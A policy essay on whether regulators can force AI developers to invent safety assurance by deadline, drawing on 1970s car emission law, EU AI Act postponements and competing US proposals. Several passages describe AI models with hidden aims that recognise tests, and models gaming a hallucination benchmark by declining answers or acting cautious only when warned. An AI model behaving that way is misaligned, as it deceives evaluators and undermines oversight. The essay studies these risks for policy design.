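Years of research without success are also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose assurance is equally likely to be within reach or at least decades away. If it is within reach, each year of research has a 50% chance of producing it, so the chance of three unsuccessful years is one in eight. If it is decades away, three unsuccessful years are nearly certain. After three such years, the chance that assurance is within reach falls from 50% to about 11%.

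The EPA could judge from carmakers' test results whether another year was likely to be enough. Without similar test results for AI safety, a legislature could still cap the total delay in advance, but the time might run out before anyone had shown that the models were safe.

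## What happens if the deadline arrives before the assurance

If a deadline arrives and no developer can show that its model is safe, the regulator can waive the standard, accept weaker evidence, or keep the models off the market. Developers will try to guess years in advance which it will choose. A developer that expects a waiver has little reason to pay for research, and one that expects the regulator to accept weaker evidence will look for the cheapest evidence that seems credible. A developer that expects the regulator to keep its model off the market will do the research if it sees a way to succeed, and otherwise fight the rule.

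Accepting weak evidence as proof of safety can do more lasting damage than granting a waiver. After a waiver, everyone knows that the standard is still unmet, but once a regulator has accepted weak evidence, developers have officially complied and have no legal reason to do better.

### A shutdown that nobody expected

On paper, the 1970 exhaust law could have halted car sales, because a carmaker could not sell its 1975 cars without certificates. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the EPA's refusal of extra time back to the agency. Judge Leventhal wrote in the ruling that this power to shut down the industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised". About one in seven American jobs depended on car production. Senator Muskie had said he expected Congress to act if a shutdown were in sight.

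George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, argued that refusing the extra year was still the safer mistake. If nobody could meet the limits in 1975, the agency could relax them then, but it probably could not restore limits it had already suspended.

The judges replied that late relaxation would hurt the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed ahead of General Motors on converters. If General Motors failed to meet the limits, the EPA would probably relax them to a level General Motors could reach, after Ford had equipped its factories for the strict ones. Ford's cars would then perform worse than General Motors' cars because they were cleaner, and the court saw no remedy for that.

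A halt is also less believable when many companies fail together. If one carmaker missed the deadline, buyers could go to the others, but nobody could replace all three. In the earlier invented example, $200 million of engineering research has a 60% chance of protecting $2 billion of profit. If rivals are going to comply, the government might be 80% likely to punish a single failure, which makes the research worth $960 million. If no rival will comply and the chance of punishment falls to 5%, the research is worth only $60 million, less than it costs. Each company therefore does best by doing what it expects the others to do, so the whole industry may invest, or almost none of it may.

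In April 1973, William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, decided against simply waiving the limits. The record published by the Senate Committee on Public Works shows that the industry was already close to meeting the original limits. Of the six General Motors test cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits and two almost did. Ruckelshaus thought models accounting for 66% of sales would almost certainly pass.

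He was more worried about production, since the industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year and had never mass-produced them. Carmakers warned about this, and so did two makers of catalysts or their components, even though a delay would reduce their sales. He might have discounted the warning if it had come only from carmakers.

He therefore had converters introduced in California first. In grams per mile, his interim limits compare with the others as follows:

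| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

This postponement kept companies working on the same technology, and carmakers fitted converters to most of their 1975 cars nationwide. The court had described a limited postponement as a "safety valve" that lets a government enforce the rest of a rule more firmly. It also said its ruling did not support further suspensions, but by 1977 there had been three more postponements.

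Ruckelshaus could set limits between the old and new ones because he had a scale for measuring emissions and a device that already achieved most of the reduction. An AI regulator without either would find it harder to give developers extra time while keeping pressure on them.

In one respect, though, a halt would be more believable for AI than it was for cars. A carmaker needed new certificates every model year, whereas an AI developer that could not release its newest model could keep selling older ones. The D.C. Circuit was inclined to accept that the exhaust law could leave buyers with fewer models and engines, provided the industry still met the basic demand for cars. An AI regulator could similarly argue that existing AI models meet most people's needs. That argument would be much weaker if the rule also covered models already on sale.

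### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amendment also gave a separate category, AI in products that already have their own safety laws, an extra year, until August 2028.

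The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, says that two delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. One was the "delayed preparation of standards", the technical documents that tell companies how to comply. The other was that member states were late in setting up the authorities and procedures to supervise and certify AI systems. The preamble does not say which delay mattered more or that compliance had become impossible. The Act also lets companies show compliance without following the official standards, though following them gives companies a legal presumption that they have complied.

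The European Commission's original proposal is better evidence that the standards were central. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the Commission wanted the duties to start after a transition period that would begin once standards were available, with December 2027 as the latest date. The law firm Cooley reports that industry and member states had complained about the pace, and that companies did not know how to demonstrate compliance without the standards. The missing standards were therefore probably the main technical cause of the postponement, but delays by national governments and pressure from industry contributed.

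The final law, which the European Parliament (2026) approved in June after reaching agreement with member states, uses fixed dates instead. This is an advantage for a forcing rule because industry experts help write European standards, and a start date that depended on finished standards would have given companies a reason to work slowly. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

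The EU's problem was nearly the reverse of the EPA's. In 1973 the EPA had a test but was unsure whether carmakers could mass-produce the technology. The EU's duties mostly concern things companies already know how to do, such as managing risks and keeping records, but companies lacked an agreed way to show they had done them well enough. A rule requiring proof that a frontier model is safe could reach its deadline before either the technology or an agreed test exists. A regulator would struggle to defend a halt in court if it had never told companies what would count as proof.

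The amendment also shows how a legislature can weaken a standard without postponing it. The AI Act had required companies to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, and it now requires them to take measures to support that literacy. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. If a legislature did the same to a safety rule, a developer could comply by trying to make its model safe, even if the attempt failed.

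But the same law also banned two more uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office power to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The duties for general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025, stayed in force.

### When a halt is the purpose

Some people would regard a halt as a success. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed it.

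Miotti's plan would have a similar effect on the systems it covers, since a company could not build them without evidence of safety. Lifland writes that the main goal should be to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten human existence until people know "with high confidence" how to do so safely. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

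On this view, the rule exists to prevent harm, so the case for it does not depend on whether it leads to an invention. A ban on a poisonous food dye has not failed if manufacturers never find a safe version. The lack of an engineering path is then a reason for the ban, because it means nobody can make the product safe.

This is a coherent answer to the objection that forcing will not work, but it makes other conditions more important. The public has to tolerate a delay that may last decades, and rivals abroad have to stop too. The government also still needs some measurement to decide which systems to ban and when to lift the ban.

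The 2025 statement would give companies a weaker reason to do research than a rule that let each developer earn its own release. No company could meet the statement's conditions alone, and if one company's research persuaded scientists and the public, the ban would presumably end for its rivals too. People who want the ban mainly to prevent harm can accept this weaker incentive, but they would probably need governments to pay for much of the safety research.

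Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder. Grace worries less about badly designed rules because she expects they will often just slow AI down by accident. They disagree in part about whether the time gained would leave people better prepared.

A legislature willing to accept a halt may also be better at forcing invention. Carmakers could see that Congress was unwilling to close their factories. If lawmakers said in advance that they preferred no new frontier models to unsafe ones, and voters agreed, developers would have more reason to take the deadline seriously. Lawmakers who support a rule only because they expect it to produce an invention are likely to abandon it when the invention does not arrive.

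### Who has to prove the danger

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects a pause but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself (the waiting period), and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models.

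The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks in the public interest.

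An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was narrower. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

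The court test matters most when nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Affirmative safety would keep that model off the market because the developer must prove it safe, while the leaked bill would allow its release because the government must prove it dangerous. Only affirmative safety therefore gives the developer a reason to reduce the uncertainty. The word "imminent" would narrow the government's power further, since a model might be dangerous mainly in situations that have not yet arisen.

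A law that puts the burden of proof on companies can still lose some of its force in court. The 1970 law required carmakers to establish that the technology was unavailable, and their tests showed that no car had met the limits after 50,000 miles. The EPA responded with a prediction based on adjusted test results. The D.C. Circuit then required the agency to show that its method was reliable, and doubted several of the assumptions behind it. For example, the agency had predicted that a Ford's emissions would fall as the car aged, whereas the National Academy of Sciences had assumed emissions would rise to 2.5 times their early level. An AI regulator that rejected a safety case might similarly have to defend its own method of judging risk.

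Amodei's November proposal would leave some legal pressure on companies even if the regulator made a mistake. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. He also wants states to keep most of their powers to go further than federal law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks that lawsuits alone would not give companies the right incentives. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that might leave no working courts.

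### Limiting computing power instead

The most direct criticism of using safety evidence to control the pace of AI comes from the AI Futures Project, where Westover criticises rules that require a company to persuade outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to stop development if the auditors are not convinced.

One objection is that deployment is not the only danger, since thieves could steal a company's research methods even if it never released a dangerous model. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Rivals would find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a slowdown now. Companies might also avoid releasing models publicly or running revealing tests, which would give people a false sense of security.

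The other main objection is that auditors would have no principled way to judge the evidence. Westover expects that this, combined with strong pressure to continue, would let companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, or be so strict that they stop American companies long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first.

Westover argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face justify slowing down without waiting for a better science of risk assessment. As a stopgap, the government could ban companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or models made after January 2026. It could also restrict spending on computing power for that research, perhaps to 10% of its level at the end of 2026 or even zero. Meanwhile, the United States would seek an international ban until people knew how to build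 powerful AI safely. If that failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time.

Larsen and Dean describe how a limit on computing power could work. A company would record every job that runs on its chips, classify each one by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them. In their illustration, the company reduces the share used for capability research from 64% to 19%:

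| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies already know how to run fewer experiments, so they would have a way to comply with this rule before its deadline. The rule would also be harder to weaken quietly than a safety case, which auditors could relax by accepting slightly weaker evidence. A legislature would have to publish a higher number to relax a 15% cap.

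Defenders of safety cases can answer that Westover attacks a narrow version of their idea. Amodei's risk assessments would also cover security and would begin before training or internal use. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block internal use than reallocate computing power, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). A rule that covered internal use would take effect earlier than one that covered only releases, though it still could not protect every research idea from theft.

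A cap also requires judgement. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot precisely define capability research, and they would count work that improves both safety and capabilities. A company would have reason to label borderline experiments safety research, and an auditor would have to decide whether to accept the label. Wrongly accepting one should matter less than approving a dangerous model, since one mislabelled experiment would add only slightly to the company's total capability research.

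More importantly, a cap does not establish whether a particular model is safe to release. A company could stay below the limit and still build a dangerous model, though it would take longer. The cap also gives the company no direct reason to work on assurance. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, of the 45 percentage points released from capability research, 32 go to serving customers and only 7 to other research, including safety. Westover's own plan would keep the international ban until there was a science of building powerful AI safely, so someone would eventually have to judge the same kind of evidence.

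These replies support having both a cap and a safety case, but not relying on the safety case alone to control pace. A cap can slow research while nobody knows how to judge the evidence, and a safety case can still stop a release when the evidence is plainly inadequate. Passing the safety case should not let a company exceed the cap, because the auditors' approval would then bring back the pressure Westover describes.

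## Which AI safety goals are ready for a forcing rule

A legislature can treat AI safety goals separately. Carmakers in the 1970s faced an exhaust rule that worked and an airbag rule that failed. Governments could likewise impose a forcing rule for one AI safety goal while funding research on another.

In the table, "yes" means a condition mostly holds, and "partly" means it holds with a serious gap. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured readiness, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably rate several conditions one step higher or lower.

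| Goal | Usable metric | Engineering path | Capable innovators | Stable target | Market leverage | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing confident false answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Safeguards against misuse for biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
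| Tools that let outsiders audit a model without copying it | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Showing that a model has no hidden aims | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Assurance for systems more capable than their overseers | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

### Confident false answers

A language model that does not know a fact can admit it or make up an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do each. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which had 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. The model cannot search for answers, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second AI model then grades each response. The guess rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among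 all the questions that the model did not get right:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Ten repeat runs on a sample of models gave almost identical overall scores, so the test is at least as repeatable as the exhaust test.

Leading models' guess rates differed widely in late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon did far better, at 11% and 4%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. Carbon also led Artificial Analysis' overall ranking when it came out, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so a strong model can guess rarely.

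Developers can also improve quickly. In September, before it revised the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% to 51% in one generation of models while raising accuracy by four points. So there is a technical way to lower the rate, and firms are able to use it.

A limit on the guess rate alone would be easy to game. Suppose that the limit is 15% and the test has 1,000 questions. The net score in this invented example is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as in the company's own scoring:

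| Model's behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 600 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 40 |
| Declines every question | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Withholds half its answers at random | 300 | 100 | 600 | 14% | 20 |
| Recognises most of its likely errors | 580 | 50 | 370 | 12% | 53 |

The model that withholds answers at random meets the limit, although it is no better at recognising its own errors and has become much less useful. The net score exposes this trick, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36 on this measure in 2025, because only three models scored above zero. A model can also raise its net score by learning more facts while guessing as often as before.

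A regulator could therefore set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum guess rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* already counts the two separately. Suppose that a law gave developers three years to reach 70% accuracy with a guess rate of at most 5%. No model in the rankings that followed Carbon's release met both limits:

- Argon met the limit on guessing, but its net score was below 46, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.
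- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it guessed on about two-thirds of the rest.
- Carbon came between them, with a guess rate of 11% and an implied accuracy of about 59%.

This would be a true forcing rule, and existing models come close enough to suggest that developers could meet it.

Developers could still cheat in other ways. A model could give vague answers, since a partly correct answer does not count as a guess. A developer could train on the published questions, but there is little sign of this so far. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. A model could also learn to be cautious only when its instructions warn against guessing, as the test's instructions do. A regulator could respond by leaving out the warning and putting the questions into ordinary-looking conversations. Wrong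 answers are also common enough that monitoring real use would reveal a large difference from the test.

The target is only partly stable because the test changes as models improve. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. Market leverage is good because the harm comes from products that companies sell. Delay is tolerable because most wrong answers do limited damage and users can check the important ones, though some bad medical or legal advice would do serious harm in the meantime.

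### Theft, misuse and outside audits

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. Preventing such theft is mostly ordinary computer security. Engineers can restrict who has access, encrypt the weights except inside protected chips, and limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so copying it at one megabyte a second would take nearly 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. Chip makers, cloud companies and security firms could all sell such protection, much as Engelhard sold catalytic converters.

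Measuring security is harder. A regulator could pay a team to try to steal a dummy file. If the team succeeds, the protection is inadequate, but if the team fails, that is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail too. The target is only partly stable because attackers improve, and AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers. Regulators have good market leverage over any developer that needs American customers, because the law can make sales depend on security wherever the company stores its weights. A developer that gives its weights away has no need to protect them from theft. Delay is only partly tolerable, because a company could keep selling its models while it improved security, but nobody can retrieve a stolen copy.

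The most useful published measure of safeguards against biological misuse is the time expert testers need to defeat them. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that testers needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of work costs $1,400. Miotti's suggested minimum of $100,000 would require 500 hours, about 70 times as long. The improvement between the two models suggests that developers could reach that minimum, and outside firms could supply the programs that screen requests.

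The target is stable because hours and dollars mean the same thing as models change. The metric is rated only "partly" because a more skilled team, or one with better AI tools, may need much less time to get past the safeguards. Market leverage is incomplete because users can strip the safeguards from openly released models, including foreign ones. Delay is dangerous because one successful misuse could kill many people. A developer could reduce that danger by restricting the riskiest biology functions to approved scientists until its safeguards met the standard.

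Audit tools could let outsiders check a model without receiving a copy, which companies hesitate to provide because it might leak. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, could let an auditor's program examine the weights and send out only agreed results. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove facts about how it trained a model without revealing the data. Both approaches offer a technical path, but neither is mature for frontier models. A tester can check whether the enclave gives the same results as full access, but showing that nothing leaked is harder.

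Chip makers and security companies have the relevant skills. The task changes little from one model to the next, and a regulator could make an audit a condition of sale. Delays in developing the tools are tolerable because auditors could work at the developer's offices in the meantime.

### Hidden aims and more capable systems

A model has a hidden aim if it pursues a goal of its own while appearing to share its developer's. No test can yet rule out a hidden aim, because the model may recognise the test, and tools that inspect its internal workings may miss the aim. Researchers also don't know what steps would lead to a better method. Developers employ people who might find one, but outsiders have little access to frontier models. Rivals could also copy a discovery for free.

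The target is partly stable. The goal stays the same, but each new model needs fresh evidence, and older tools may not work on it. A rule on sales would miss harm that a model causes during testing and would not reach developers that sell only abroad. The rating for delay is "no" because no one knows how long it would last, and the harm could be irreversible.

Assurance for systems more capable than their overseers has the same gaps in market leverage and tolerable delay. People would also be unable to judge much of such a system's work, including any safety research it did, so they would have no reliable way to recognise success and no list of steps towards it. The same researchers could work on the problem with AI help, but they could not be sure the help was sound. The target is unstable because each improvement could make the system harder for people and their tools to assess.

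### What the law requires now

Current law on frontier AI concerns mostly procedures. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 53, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the RAISE Act. The table combines their accounts with a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*:

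| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, with the same disclosure | Expected, with exceptions |
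| Time to report serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

All three also require security measures. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life. The code sets no target beyond companies' current abilities, though a strict regulator could read "adequate" to mean more than any company can now achieve.

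The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to demanding new technology. Companies will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method. This is still technology-following, since the duty rises only after somebody has invented a better method. Much of the code was also already familiar to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant language in at least five companies' documents for most of the measures it examined. However, companies may do less than their documents promise. CSIS cites an index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The code could therefore improve the weaker companies' practices without forcing any new technology.

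The American laws are milder because stricter versions failed. A California legislative analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" (California State Assembly). Legislators in both states added a requirement for outside evaluation to their bills and then removed it, although Illinois has since passed a law with that requirement.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes something closer to a forcing rule. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and raise them over time, and it could require more than any developer had shown to be feasible. New standards could never guarantee less safety than the previous ones. This would make the target more predictable. But a developer that demonstrated a stronger measure could prompt the regulator to require it, so developers would have the same reason to hide progress that carmakers had.

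### Choosing the instrument

The goal of reducing false answers is ready for a performance limit with a deadline and a penalty. For weight security, misuse safeguards and audit tools, a legislature could set staged milestones, as governments did when they agreed to halve CFC use before agreeing to end it. It could require misuse safeguards to withstand 20 hours of expert attack after one year, 100 after two and 500 after four. Independent teams would test the safeguards, and the regulator could review the last milestone after seeing the first results. Milestones for audit tools could cover small models first and frontier models later.

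Research on hidden aims and more capable systems needs funding before regulators set a deadline. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and prestigious awards. The tax credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for research into rare diseases. Regulators later approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases. But they could test whether each drug worked, and nobody has an equivalent test for hidden aims.

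A tax credit may also be too small. In the earlier invented example, a $200 million programme of basic research is worth only $20 million to the firm that pays for it. A credit covering half the cost would still leave the firm paying $100 million, and the firm would break even only if the credit covered 90%. If a law instead required ten firms to pay $20 million each into a shared programme, it would be fully funded, and the research would be worth as much to each firm as it paid.

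Required spending could also make voluntary promises enforceable. Arbel writes that OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. The main difficulty is that companies could label ordinary product work as safety research. Much research improves both safety and capability, so they could do this without the elaborate schemes that Arbel thinks would be irrational for a modest subsidy. Paying the money to outside researchers would reduce this problem if they had enough access to the models.

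Prizes reward results instead of spending, so the sponsor needs a way to recognise success. A sponsor could train hidden aims into some models and pay the team that found the most. The winning tools might still miss aims that arose by accident, so such a prize would support research but not provide assurance.

### Whether easier goals would crowd out harder ones

The goals that are most ready for a forcing rule may be the least important. A model that admits when it does not know a point of law could still have hidden aims. If the law set a deadline only for reducing false answers, developers might move researchers and computing power away from the harder problem of hidden aims. They could be more tempted to do so as AI agents get better at fixing failures that have benchmarks. Legislators and the public might also mistake compliance with a narrow rule for evidence that a model is safe in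 general.

This is a good objection to starting with false answers, because the people who would reduce them train models and could otherwise work on alignment. It is weaker against the other goals. Security engineers and chip designers would do most of the work on protecting weights, and few of them would otherwise study hidden aims. Their work would also protect later progress on alignment, because a thief could run a stolen model without the monitors or safeguards that the developer's safety case relied on. Better audit tools would let more outsiders look for hidden aims. Misuse for biological weapons could be catastrophic in its own right.

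A legislature could also attach a research requirement to each limit, so that a company could not pay for compliance by cutting work on the harder goals. It would be more difficult to stop politicians from treating the easier rule as enough. If a legislature could pass only one of these rules, a rule on weight security would be a better choice than one on false answers, even though weight security meets fewer of the conditions.
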